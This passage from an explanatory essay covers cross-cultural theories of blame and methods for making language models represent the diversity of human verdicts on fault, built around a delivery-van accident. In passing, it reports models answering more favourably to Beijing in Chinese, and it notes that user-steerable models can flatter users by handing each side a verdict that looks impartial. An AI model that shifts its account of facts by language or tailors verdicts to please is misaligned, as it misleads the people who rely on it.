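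The language of a question can also change a model's account of the facts. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that training data included Chinese state media. If a user asks who was to blame for a public disaster in China, a model might therefore answer differently in the two languages even if it applied the same theory of blame in both, because it would be starting from different accounts of what officials did.

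Naming a nationality seems more direct, and it does change some answers. According to Sun and Wang, telling a model to take the role of a Chinese person could alter the cultural tendencies that Lu's team reported. On surveys of values, though, a Chinese persona only marginally reduced models' resemblance to Western populations, according to Powdthavee's summary of Haslett's results. Personas from 19 countries also did not remove the gender effect that Sharma and colleagues found in verdicts of fault. The researchers did not measure whether these personas brought the verdicts any closer to those of people in the 19 countries.

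A persona may also produce a stereotype. A model told to answer as a Japanese person may talk about harmony and the group because much English-language writing about Japan does. It could do this and still divide the blame for the van accident exactly as it did without the persona.

A convincing test would give the same cases to a model and to people from the society being studied, changing one factor that affects blame at a time. For Japan, the van case with a newly arrived manager would be a good start. Suppose a model blamed the new manager more when it answered in Japanese, or as a Japanese person, and the increase was about as large as the difference between Zemba's Japanese and American students over the new school principal. The model would then be reproducing at least one part of how the Japanese students assign blame.

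## Is one theory of blame correct?

Surveys and experiments describe how people blame. Deciding how people should blame also requires a moral premise, for example that nobody deserves criticism for what they could not have prevented, or that people should be judged by the rules of their own society. So even a model that matched the Japanese students in Zemba's study exactly would not show that they were right to blame the new principal. A developer who trains a model to match majority verdicts also relies on a moral premise, that the majority's verdict is the right one to give.

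### What disagreement can prove

Relativists about blame hold that different standards are correct for different societies. The fact that standards vary doesn't show whether relativists are right. When people disagreed about whether the earth moves, one side was wrong, but the British can drive on the left and Americans on the right without either making a mistake. Deciding which of these cases blame resembles requires an argument about blame itself.

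Widespread agreement is also weak evidence that a theory of blame is correct, because people can share a bias. The outcome effect may be one such bias, since most people blamed Kneer and Machery's two mothers equally when they compared the cases side by side. But we would need a further argument to show that judgments made side by side are more reliable than judgments made separately.

It helps to separate three kinds of disagreement about the van case:

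- **Facts.** One reader thinks almost anybody would stop checking the mirrors after 14 hours at work, while another thinks most drivers would still look.
- **Weights.** Both readers agree about what exhaustion does to attention, but disagree about how far it should reduce blame, or whether the cyclist's injury should increase it.
- **Bearers of blame.** One reader thinks a firm can deserve blame, and the other thinks only people can.

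Evidence can settle some disagreements about facts. Researchers could measure how often tired and rested drivers fail to look, but they could not show for certain that this driver would have looked after six hours. Evidence can also show that an apparent disagreement about weights is really about facts. For example, people sometimes blame a careless person more after a bad outcome because they now think the risk was higher.

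But once two readers agree on the risk, the hours and the driver's state of mind, no further measurement will settle how much exhaustion excuses the driver. A complete chart of who decides what at the firm won't settle whether such a structure is enough to make a firm blameworthy, either. Philosophers who study free will have a similar disagreement. *Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister, 2019) points out that virtually all of them accept that people can deliberate rationally and act on the result. They disagree about whether that is enough for the kind of freedom that makes people morally responsible.

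### Strawson on resentment and goodwill

Some philosophers have tried to justify blame by its usefulness in controlling behaviour. Others have thought it requires a freedom that people would lack if determinism were true, meaning roughly that earlier events fix everything anyone does. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argued that both sides overlook what blame is. People who live together expect some goodwill from one another, and they react with gratitude or resentment depending on whether they get it. Someone who treads on your hand out of contempt may hurt you no more than someone who does it while trying to help you, but you will resent it far more. Moral indignation is resentment felt on behalf of someone else.

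Strawson distinguished two kinds of reason for not resenting someone who injures us. If the person has an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", the injury did not show ill will, and he is still answerable for what he does. With a small child or a severely deluded adult, other people stop expecting ordinary goodwill and take what Strawson called the objective attitude. They think about how to treat, train or manage the person, and no longer really quarrel or reason with him.

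He put great strain in the second group, as a temporary state in which a person "wasn't himself". So exhaustion would be a different kind of plea from ignorance. A van driver who did not know that the reversing camera had failed has an ordinary excuse, while one who pleads exhaustion is asking people to make allowances for an abnormal state.

Strawson thought human beings could not give up this whole web of attitudes, and that it "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". People can still criticise and change particular practices within it. He acknowledged that history and anthropology had shown how much these attitudes vary, and that his own descriptions probably reflected his time and place. He claimed only that without some form of these attitudes there would be nothing recognisable as human society.

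This argument supports a shared practice of blaming, but it does not settle how much intent and outcome should each count. The Yasawans' judgments fit it only partly. They judged accidents slightly more harshly than failed attempts, which is hard to explain if blame responds only to ill will. Even if people cannot stop resenting one another, they may still be wrong about who deserves it.

### Sommers on honour and retaliation

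Tamler Sommers argues in his book *Relative Justice* (2012) that no theory of moral responsibility is objectively correct, a position he calls metaskepticism. It differs from relativism because Sommers does not think each society's standard is correct for that society. It also differs from the view that nobody is ever responsible, because that view is itself a theory of responsibility. The philosopher Zac Cogley explains and criticises the argument in a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

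Sommers observes that philosophers defend their theories by appealing to intuitions about cases, and that these intuitions vary. He contrasts societies such as the United States today, where a state enforces the rules and strangers routinely cooperate, with honour cultures, where the state offers little protection, resources are scarce and theft is a constant danger. Western theories usually hold a person responsible only if they controlled what happened and either intended it or were negligent. In some honour cultures, a murdered man's relatives may kill any member of the murderer's clan. In Greek drama, Agamemnon is held responsible for a choice that the gods forced on him.

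Universalists, who think the same conditions of responsibility apply everywhere, can reply that people would agree if they knew all the facts and reasoned without bias. Sommers doubts this. He argues that people absorb norms from those around them, and that different norms are rational in different surroundings. Where nobody can call the police, a family known for avenging every injury may be safer than one that waits for proof against a particular man. More information would not lead that family to judge blame the way people in Los Angeles do.

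Cogley objects that it can be rational to hold someone responsible without believing that they are responsible. In an Icelandic saga, Sam tortures Hrafnkel, who later takes revenge by killing Sam's brother, and the judges refuse to prosecute. They may have thought the brother had done nothing wrong but accepted a rule that allowed Hrafnkel to kill him. Modern courts do something similar when they apply strict liability. Cogley's objection seems right, and it weakens Sommers's argument considerably, because many of Sommers's examples are practices of retaliation, which can be useful even if no one believes the victims deserve it. Sommers can still ask what would persuade a judge who did believe that the brother deserved to die, and a universalist can't just assume that such an argument exists.

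Sommers can be a metaskeptic about blame without doubting morality in general, and he condemns honour killings as wrong. Since he thinks no theory of responsibility is true, he compares them by how well they fit with other beliefs, what good they do and how hard they would be to give up. He ends by tentatively arguing that we should hold nobody responsible, because this would be fairer. But he admits that if someone deliberately hurt his newborn daughter, he would feel that the person deserved to suffer, which is the kind of reaction Strawson thought people could not give up altogether.

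### Do people use one set of criteria?

A single person may also judge by different criteria in different cases. In *Variantism about Responsibility*, Doris, Knobe and Woolfolk (2007) reject the assumption that one set of criteria fits every case. A variantist might apply one test to friends and a slightly different one to strangers. In *Responsibility*, Knobe and Doris (2010) develop the idea into a dilemma. A critical paper, *In Defense of Invariantism About Moral Responsibility*, describes the dilemma and the evidence for it.

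In one experiment, participants read about Universe A, where earlier events determine everything that happens. Only 5% said a person there could be fully morally responsible. But when other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% said he was fully responsible. In another experiment, participants blamed a man less for smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger than for doing it calmly. But they praised a man who impulsively gave his jacket to a homeless person about as much as one who had thought it over. If ordinary judgments follow different criteria in different cases, a philosopher has to either stop looking for one set of criteria or accept that the set won't match most of those judgments.

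According to the critical paper, most of these studies asked about blame and not about responsibility, so the answers may not all concern the same thing. That objection is fair, but it does little to support a single theory of blame.

A better reply is that one rule can treat different cases differently. Suppose people judge an impulsive act by whether the person who did it would approve of it when calm. Most people would regret smashing a window but not giving away a jacket, so this rule would reduce the blame for the smashed window without reducing the praise for the gift. Similarly, someone who expects more of a friend than of a stranger may be applying a single rule about what people owe each other.

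The answers about Universe A are harder to reconcile. If nobody there can be fully responsible, then Bill isn't, so anyone who gave both answers would contradict themselves. This conflict is a reason to reconsider one of the answers, not evidence that each is correct in its own setting.

### Bill and Martin in twenty countries

The largest cross-cultural test of these questions, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half read another version of Bill's story, in which he kills his family with a bomb in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. The others read about Martin, who is deciding whether to kill a friend. Scientists have secretly put a chip in his brain and will use it to make him kill the friend if he decides not to. He decides to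 kill the friend, so they never intervene. Neither man could have avoided the killing, but Martin's decision was his own in a way that Bill's arguably was not. The ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| | Martin | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Said he acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Blame | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Punishment | 6.0 | 5.0 |

On average, participants blamed both men, even though they thought Bill had little control. In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, they usually blamed Martin more than Bill. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, there was no clear difference in blame or punishment between the two.

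Hannikainen and his co-authors suggest that Asian participants saw both men as driven by outside pressures, so where those pressures began mattered less to them. But the study did not measure how participants explained the killings. If outside pressure worked as an excuse, Asian participants should have been lenient towards Bill, but they gave him about 0.8 points more blame than Europeans did. This fits the earlier evidence that people who give more weight to circumstances aren't necessarily more forgiving.

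The comparison has other weaknesses. Bill kills four people so that he can be with his secretary, while Martin kills a man who is having an affair with his wife, so participants had other reasons to judge the two men differently. Almost a third of those who read about Bill did not accept or did not understand that earlier events had determined his decision, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

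Disagreement within regions was as important as disagreement between them. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalysed the answers about whether Bill acted freely. Participants split almost evenly in every region, with no significant difference between regions. Knobe, who had helped argue that criteria vary, writes that he had expected cultures to differ much more on philosophical questions than they do. But he accepts that the regional differences over Martin are real.

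Participants who did better on a short test of careful thinking were less likely to say that Bill was free, and they blamed him slightly less. The relationship was weak, and careful people can reason well from a false premise, so the result does not settle whether Bill deserved blame. It does show that two people from the same city may disagree about him for reasons unrelated to their culture.

### Control, fairness and separate persons

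Universalists can accept different verdicts in different places. A single rule about reasonable care, for example, can require more of people where water is scarce. But universalists still have to defend the rule itself, and they have three main ways of doing so.

One consideration is control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible roughly means crediting them with certain capacities and seeing the act as a result of their using those capacities. Someone who had no part in an act used no capacities in it. Another consideration is fairness. Blame and punishment are burdens, and it seems unfair to impose them on people who had no reasonable chance to avoid them. The third is what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Each person has only one life, and a benefit to a clan does not make up for the loss to the member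 who dies for it.

A supporter of feuds could accept the demand for fairness but apply it differently. If a family shares in what its members gain and protects them when they are in trouble, perhaps it is fair that it also shares their punishments. The universalist has to answer that guilt, unlike a debt, cannot pass from one person to another. Cogley points out that even people who feud care about some link between the wrongdoer and the person who suffers for it, since Hrafnkel killed Sam's brother and not a stranger. But that link was kinship, which the argument from separate persons says should not count, so the two sides still disagree about which link is required.

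Universalists also disagree with each other. Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, holds that responsibility depends only on a person's mental states at the time of acting. On that view, the van driver is equally responsible whether the cyclist is injured or jumps clear. Others think the injury adds to what the driver is responsible for. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, traces the field's "messy and wildly divergent" theories to disputes about its methods and subject that go back to Strawson's lecture. So even if one theory of blame is correct, experts don't yet agree on which one it is.

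### A murderer's brother and a corrupt office

Suppose a man commits a murder and flees, and the victim's family wants his brother punished instead. The brother knew nothing about the plan. A universalist who bases blame on control would say the brother should clearly go free. If the brother had known and could have stopped the murder, the universalist would blame him, but only for his own failure to act.

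Strawson's account also favours the brother, since he has shown the victim no ill will. But it gives an outsider fewer arguments against people whose resentment extends to whole families. The outsider would have to appeal to something in those people's own practice, such as the excuses they accept when one of their relatives is the target. Sommers would deny that there is any fact about whether the brother deserves punishment. He could still condemn the punishment for the suffering it causes, but he couldn't use the most obvious objection, that the brother didn't do it. A variantist can report that people judge relatives and strangers by different criteria, but needs a further moral argument to decide whether kinship justifies this.

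Suppose an official takes bribes for building permits. Everyone in the office does, the superiors take a share, and anyone who refuses is sent to a worse post. The facts matter more in this case, because the pressure is a good excuse if refusing would have put the official's family in danger but a poor one if it would only have meant losing a pleasant office. A universalist can blame the official less the more harm refusing would have brought. On Strawson's account, "they left him no alternative" is an excuse only if it is true, and a family that could not afford the bribe may still resent the official who turned them away. Excusing every official as a product of the system also has a drawback, because it treats them as people to be managed rather than reasoned with.

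Sommers would compare the effects of different rules. Blaming junior officials may do little where nobody can safely report a bribe, but do more where inspectors act on reports. The experiments on Universe A suggest that people might say in general that nobody in such an office can be fully to blame, yet blame this official severely after hearing about one family that lost its home. If so, their verdict would depend on how the question was asked, and they would have to decide which answer to keep.

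In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's act, and so causes it, can be fully blameworthy for it without being the only one to blame. The superiors could then deserve full blame for the bribes while the official keeps whatever blame the pressure does not excuse. This gives a reason to doubt that blaming the superiors more means blaming the official less, which people may assume in both general and particular answers. The argument applies less well to the depot manager, who let a danger continue but did not intend anyone to drive carelessly.

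### Who speaks for a culture?

To judge the brother or the official by local standards, someone has to find out what those standards are, and the people who state them most confidently often have the most power. In some honour cultures, men kill women who have been raped because they count the rape as sex outside marriage. A researcher who asked the heads of families might record this as the culture's view of responsibility, although the women who could be killed under the rule had no say in it. Sommers himself notes that people who lived under many of the norms he describes criticised them.

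The problem also arises where no one is oppressed. If a region splits 53 to 47 over whether Bill acted freely, a model that adopts the majority's answer as the region's view misrepresents almost half the people there.

An outside theory would not necessarily be kinder to dissenters. In an Enga community, relatives usually help to pay for an accident, so a court that allowed only the person at fault to pay could leave the victim with less money. Local critics might want to excuse poorer relatives rather than abolish shared payment, and the court's rule would override them as well as the elders. Outside theories are also political. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of her book, the philosopher Michelle Ciurria argues that every account of moral responsibility is political and that current theories tend to ignore this, at the expense of oppressed groups.

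Both objections are good, and both are reasons to ask the people who would bear the blame whether they accept the rule, and to find out whether they could safely object. People can learn to accept unfair treatment, so their agreement would not prove the rule right. If they disagreed, the rule could still be right, but "our culture believes this" would not be enough to defend it.

### What someone unsure can still conclude

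A person who cannot choose between these theories can still reject verdicts that depend on factual errors and look for verdicts that several theories support. In the van case, the manager knew about the danger, could have acted and showed little concern for the people at risk. Blaming such managers might also prevent accidents. So Strawson, a universalist who relies on control and someone who judges blame by its effects all have reason to blame the manager. None of them has a good reason to blame the driver's brother.

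They may still disagree about the driver, and a model can answer honestly by explaining what the disagreement depends on. Exhaustion may excuse carelessness, in which case the driver deserves much less blame than a rested driver would. But it excuses much less if it was a reason to stop driving and the driver could have stopped without losing the job.

Some decisions do not require knowing which theory of blame is correct. The firm can pay the cyclist's medical bills and shorten the shifts whether or not a firm can deserve blame. But dismissing the driver would be a serious wrong if exhaustion is a good excuse. Refusing to blame anyone can also do harm, since the cyclist may reasonably take it to mean that the injury did not matter. Uncertainty about the correct theory is therefore a stronger reason against punishing the driver than against asking the driver to apologise.

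## How could a model represent several theories of blame at once?

A model could represent several theories of blame in three ways. It could set out several views of the van accident (Overton pluralism), answer from whichever view the user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give each verdict as often as people do (distributional pluralism). *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes these as forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing a model to serve people with differing values.

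### What each kind would answer

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton answer about the van would include three views: some people blame the driver most, because anyone who reverses should look first; others blame the manager most, who knew about the danger and had time to act; and others blame the firm for setting 14-hour shifts.

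Listing three views might help the driver's spouse, but a claims tool needs a single percentage. A list can also mislead by giving equal space to a view held by 3% of people and one held by 60%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Somebody must also decide which answers are reasonable. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can count as reasonable because a large part of the population agrees with it, so blaming the driver's brother might count in a community that believes in family guilt. They allow developers to exclude some answers anyway, but a developer who excluded this one would be applying a theory of blame.

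**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen viewpoint. If a user says that exhaustion is no excuse and that firms cannot deserve blame, the model might assign 80% to the driver and 20% to the manager. If the user says that knowledge of the danger matters most, it might assign 20% to the driver, 50% to the manager and 30% to the firm. This would suit an insurer with written rules, or someone trying to understand the other side of a quarrel.

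Letting users choose the standard also makes it easy for the model to flatter them. The driver and the cyclist can each pick a standard that favors them and get a verdict that looks impartial. If the user names a group instead of a set of rules, the model may answer with a stereotype, as it may when told to adopt a national persona.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the proportions a population gives them. Suppose 50% of a population mainly blame the driver, 30% the firm and 20% the manager. Over many separate conversations, a model that matched them would name each one in about those proportions. A researcher could use such a model to predict survey results.

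Someone who asks only once gets one of the three verdicts by chance, so the driver and the cyclist could describe the accident in the same words and get different answers. The model could avoid this by giving an Overton answer that reports the proportion of people behind each verdict, instead of drawing one verdict at random. It would still have to choose which population to represent, and British cyclists and Japanese managers might divide very differently.

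### Too little disagreement and too little indecision

Ordinary chatbots give much more uniform verdicts than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 1,618 dilemmas rewritten from AITA posts. They kept all 51,776 individual human judgments of whether the poster had behaved acceptably, not just each majority verdict. They had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had. If people judged the conduct acceptable 60% of the time and a model did so 90% of the time, the gap was 30 percentage points.

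GPT models did best, with an average gap of about 25 points. They came close to people's judgments when at least 90% of people agreed, but the gap grew to about 34 points when people split almost evenly. In those cases, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 5 points where 95% of people agree and 45 points where 55% do. The wider gap in contested cases therefore shows only that models commit to one answer where people are divided, not that they understand those cases less well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that, on questions about how to behave in everyday situations, all 25 models tested were far from the human split when people disagreed.

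The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values than people's. Russo's team sorted the values in both sets of reasons into 60 groups, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common groups made up 82% of the mentions in the models' reasons but only 35% in people's.

An individual can also be undecided. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When a choice was required, 17% of people's answers went against the human majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference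 for most models.

The models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by three of the same researchers, usually preferred to choose a patient at random. They judged it unfair to decide by a patient's past behaviour, which is different from being unable to decide, so this result need not conflict with the point above. How often a model chooses at random is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty unless the model also gives its reasons.

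People's coin flips are also ambiguous. Hosseini, quoted in the university news report *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. If so, a model that copied their rate of indecision would copy some reluctance to take responsibility along with real doubt.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps may have changed.

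### Training on how people split

The second round of a chatbot's training, which rewards answers that raters prefer, probably causes part of the gap between its answers and people's. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to opinion surveys, where 0 means identical proportions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after it.

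An alternative is to train the model on the full spread of people's answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, did this in three steps:

1. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including surveys and ratings on which people disagree.
2. They gave the model a description of a task, followed by a series of examples in random order. Many of these series came from a single person.
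3. They adjusted the model to predict each answer from the description and the examples before it.

Suppose that 70% of raters blame the van driver and 30% blame the firm, and that the model gives "the driver" a probability of q. Its average penalty in training is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so the model does best by learning the actual split. If training rewarded only the more popular answer, the model would do best by always blaming the driver.

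The researchers applied the method to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested each on seven new sets of questions, making 21 comparisons. The retrained models matched the target proportions better than the original models did in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The chatbot versions of the same models did worse than the originals on all seven sets. But the retrained models were generally worse than the chatbots at ordinary tasks with one right answer. The test questions covered subjects such as political opinions and film reviews, not fault.

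In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer in opinion surveys. On new questions from the same surveys, its average distance from people's answers was 0.13, down from 0.22 before this training. How well the improvement carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. Training the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* made it lose some of its ability to write creatively. If larger models behave similarly, a developer who trains a model on the spread of opinion about car accidents can't assume that its verdicts on family quarrels will improve, or that its other abilities will stay the same.

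Russo's team widened the range of verdicts without retraining the model. They counted how often people appealed to each value when discussing a given topic, such as family or work. Each time they asked the model about a dilemma, they drew a few values at random in roughly those proportions and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for the best result without this method. In contested dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5.

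The last figure looks too good. Each dilemma had 32 human judgments on average, and the model answered it as many times as people had. In an evenly split case, a model with exactly the right chance of giving each verdict would still miss the human share by about 7 points on average across 32 random answers. The researchers also drew the values from people's comments on the same dilemmas, so the method might do worse on new ones. The values are also broad, so a model can't work out from a reader's concern for responsibility how much exhaustion should excuse the driver.

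### Combining models and asking the public for principles

Another approach keeps different viewpoints in separate models. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes six small models, each trained on news or social media with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant, that comment on a question for a larger model. For an Overton answer, the larger model summarises all the comments. For a steered answer, it selects the comment that best fits the requested viewpoint. For a distributional answer, it makes a separate prediction from each comment and averages the predictions, giving more weight to larger communities.

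The combined system covered, on average, 68.5% more of the relevant values than the comparison methods. The gains in steering were smaller. With ChatGPT as the larger model, accuracy in predicting the most common survey answer in a particular American group rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. All these models are now old, but the design still lets developers add a model for a missing community without retraining the rest. Developers can also train a single small model to present several viewpoints, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

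The difficulty in modeling blame is choosing which communities to represent. American conservatives and progressives may disagree about the van driver, but neither group's news coverage is likely to represent people who would blame a newly arrived manager. If no component represents a view, changing the components' weights cannot add it to the larger model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) also warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* against weighting every component equally, because splitting one viewpoint into two components can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion has changed.

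Using several general-purpose chatbots doesn't help much. In Russo's study, a panel of all ten models had an average gap of 22 points, compared with 23 for the best single model. Letting models discuss a question may not help either. Flechtner (2026) found in *The Deliberative Deficit* that groups of models had about a third of the diversity of perspectives of human citizens' assemblies. Discussion brought people's views closer together but moved the models' views further apart.

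Developers can also ask the public for principles. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model grade answers against written principles, and in Collective Constitutional AI those principles came from public input. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) see this as an improvement on principles that researchers write ad hoc, but developers must then decide how to combine what different people propose.

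Principles are easier to read and criticise than millions of ratings. But people who disagree about the van driver could all endorse the principle "take account of circumstances that make it hard to be careful", because it doesn't specify how much weight those circumstances should get. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design that would make the weights visible. People would rate answers on each principle separately, and the model would learn to predict those ratings and, separately, how to combine them. A critic could then see that the model counts exhaustion as a reason for leniency but gives it a tenth of the weight of the driver's duty to look.

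### Simulated juries with chosen members

Most systems that learn from people's judgments follow the majority view among whoever happened to provide them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new case. Its operator then explicitly chooses what kinds of raters sit on the jury.

For the van case, an insurer might set up a jury of four delivery drivers, four cyclists and four managers. The system would pick raters who fit those seats, predict the share of blame each would assign to the driver, and average the predictions. It would repeat this many times with other raters in the same seats and report the median of the averages. It could also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. If replacing two cyclists with drivers were enough, the insurer would know that the decision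 depended heavily on the jury's makeup.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive online comments. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times the dataset's default share of non-white jurors, and these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

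An open list of jurors gives the van driver something specific to object to, unlike a chatbot's hidden mixture of raters. The system only predicts the jurors' views, though, and it can't represent a group that never rated anything. The insurer also has an interest in the result and could influence it by choosing the jurors. Even if the jurors are chosen fairly, the system averages their views, which may produce a verdict that none of them would accept.

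### What an average loses

Suppose two communities of equal size judge the van case as follows.

| | Driver | Manager | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Second community | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 45% | 15% | 40% |

Nobody in either community thinks that the driver and the firm are about equally to blame. The average might be a sensible settlement if both sides prefer it to continuing the dispute, but it would be false to present it as what people think. It also isn't based on any theory of blame. If someone asked why the driver deserves 45%, the model would have to invent a reason, because the figure comes from averaging the judgments of people who accept exhaustion as an excuse and people who don't.

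Whether the compromise is the best choice depends on what the developer wants to maximise. Say that members of each community would rate their own verdict 9 out of 10, the other community's verdict 1, and the average 4. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining such ratings, which for two equal communities with ratings r₁ and r₂ becomes

W = ((r₁^(1−α) + r₂^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α))

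The number α sets how much the formula favours the less satisfied side. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, so either community's own verdict scores 5 and the compromise scores 4. When α is 0.5, all three verdicts score 4. When α is above 0.5, the compromise scores highest. The developer cannot determine which value of α to use by surveying opinions about the van.

Averages also reward exaggeration. If one rater thinks the driver deserves 30% of the blame and two others say 60%, the average is 50%. The first rater can reduce it to 40% by saying 0%. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median, the middle answer, would stay at 60% either way. But the shares in a claims tool have to add up to 100%, and medians may not. If three raters divide the blame 70/10/20, 20/20/60 and 30/50/20, the medians are 30, 20 and 20, which add up to 70. Scaling them up to 100 would make each party's share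 depend on the medians for the others, so raters could again benefit from exaggerating.

Near-duplicate answers can change a result too. Suppose six raters prefer a reply that mainly blames the driver, and four prefer one that mainly blames the firm. The Borda count gives a reply one point each time a rater ranks it above another reply, so the reply blaming the driver wins by 6 to 4. If we add a slightly clumsier version of the reply blaming the firm, and all ten raters rank it just below the original, the reply blaming the driver gets 12 points, two from each of its six supporters. The original reply blaming the firm now wins with 14, two from each of its four supporters and one from each of the other six, although nobody's opinion about the accident has changed. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard methods of training on human preferences implicitly use the Borda count, and chatbots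 often produce several versions of one answer.

### When majorities contradict each other

Majority votes on the parts of a question can conflict with a majority vote on the whole. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the firm's three directors ran into it when they voted on shorter shifts. Suppose three judges agree that the depot manager is to blame only if the manager had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the accident.

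| | Duty? | Capacity? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judges who are each consistent can together find that a manager had the duty and the capacity but is still not to blame. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes a real example, the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*. A new trial required both that a confession had been coerced and that it had affected the outcome, and the justices' votes on those questions conflicted with their votes on the result.

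The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on duty and capacity, which would make the manager blameworthy, or only on blame, which would clear the manager. Under the first procedure, the court's reasons fit its verdict, but two of the three judges reject that verdict. Under the second, most of the judges agree with the verdict, but no reason for it has majority support.

A developer could run into the same problem without holding a vote, by building a dataset that records the majority's view of each person's duty, capacity and blame separately. From the case above, a model would learn that someone can have both the duty and the capacity to prevent harm, offer no excuse, and still deserve no blame, which no judge believes. Keeping each rater's answers together would prevent this.

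*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that the paradox's practical importance is uncertain. If three judges answered both questions by tossing fair coins, the paradox would appear in 6 of 64 equally likely combinations, or about 9% of the time, but real judges don't decide like that.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual opinions into group decisions, contains several proofs that no method has every desirable property. The simplest difficulty arises when three readers rank the driver, the manager and the firm from most to least to blame. The first ranks them driver, manager, firm. The second ranks them manager, firm, driver, and the third ranks them firm, driver, manager. Two of the three put the driver above the manager, two put the manager above the firm, and two put the firm above the driver, so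 the majority's ranking is circular.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a method turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If the method ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and compares any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

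This rules out a perfectly neutral procedure that would spare developers from choosing between theories of blame, but it leaves room for good ones. Conitzer and colleagues explain that many workable methods drop the last condition, so the group's choice between the driver and the manager can also depend on how people rank the firm. These methods can put different parties first, and somebody has to choose a method. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) reports that nearly all alternatives to majority voting meet the same deadlock, but that a best rule exists once someone has chosen a standard of performance. For blame, that standard might include how much worse it is to condemn an innocent manager than to clear a guilty one.

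The theorems also don't show that every verdict is equally good, because they concern how to combine opinions, regardless of the quality of those opinions. They don't apply to an Overton answer either, since it reports that the three readers disagree and doesn't need a group ranking. Conitzer and colleagues mention another option, building different systems for different groups. That could work for personal advice, but not for the van claim, because the driver and the cyclist need the same verdict.

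### How to test a model for pluralism about blame

To test for pluralism, researchers would have to keep the cases on which people disagree, which most benchmarks of fault remove. They would also need enough raters from each society concerned. If 100 people split evenly over the van driver, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a model that differs from that split by 5 points may still be right. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies in or close to this field and found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

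A model can match people's judgments overall and still be badly wrong about each community. Suppose two communities are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other mainly blame the driver. A model that swapped these two figures would still match the combined figure of 50% exactly. Researchers therefore need to score the model on each community separately.

For Overton answers, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's positions that people hold. If people hold four positions on the van case and the model lists five, including three that people hold, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A model can raise its coverage by listing every possible position, but its validity would fall. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two existing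 tests of coverage. In one, people judge whether an answer represents their view. The other, PluralEval, extracts opinions from online discussions and checks which ones appear in the model's answers.

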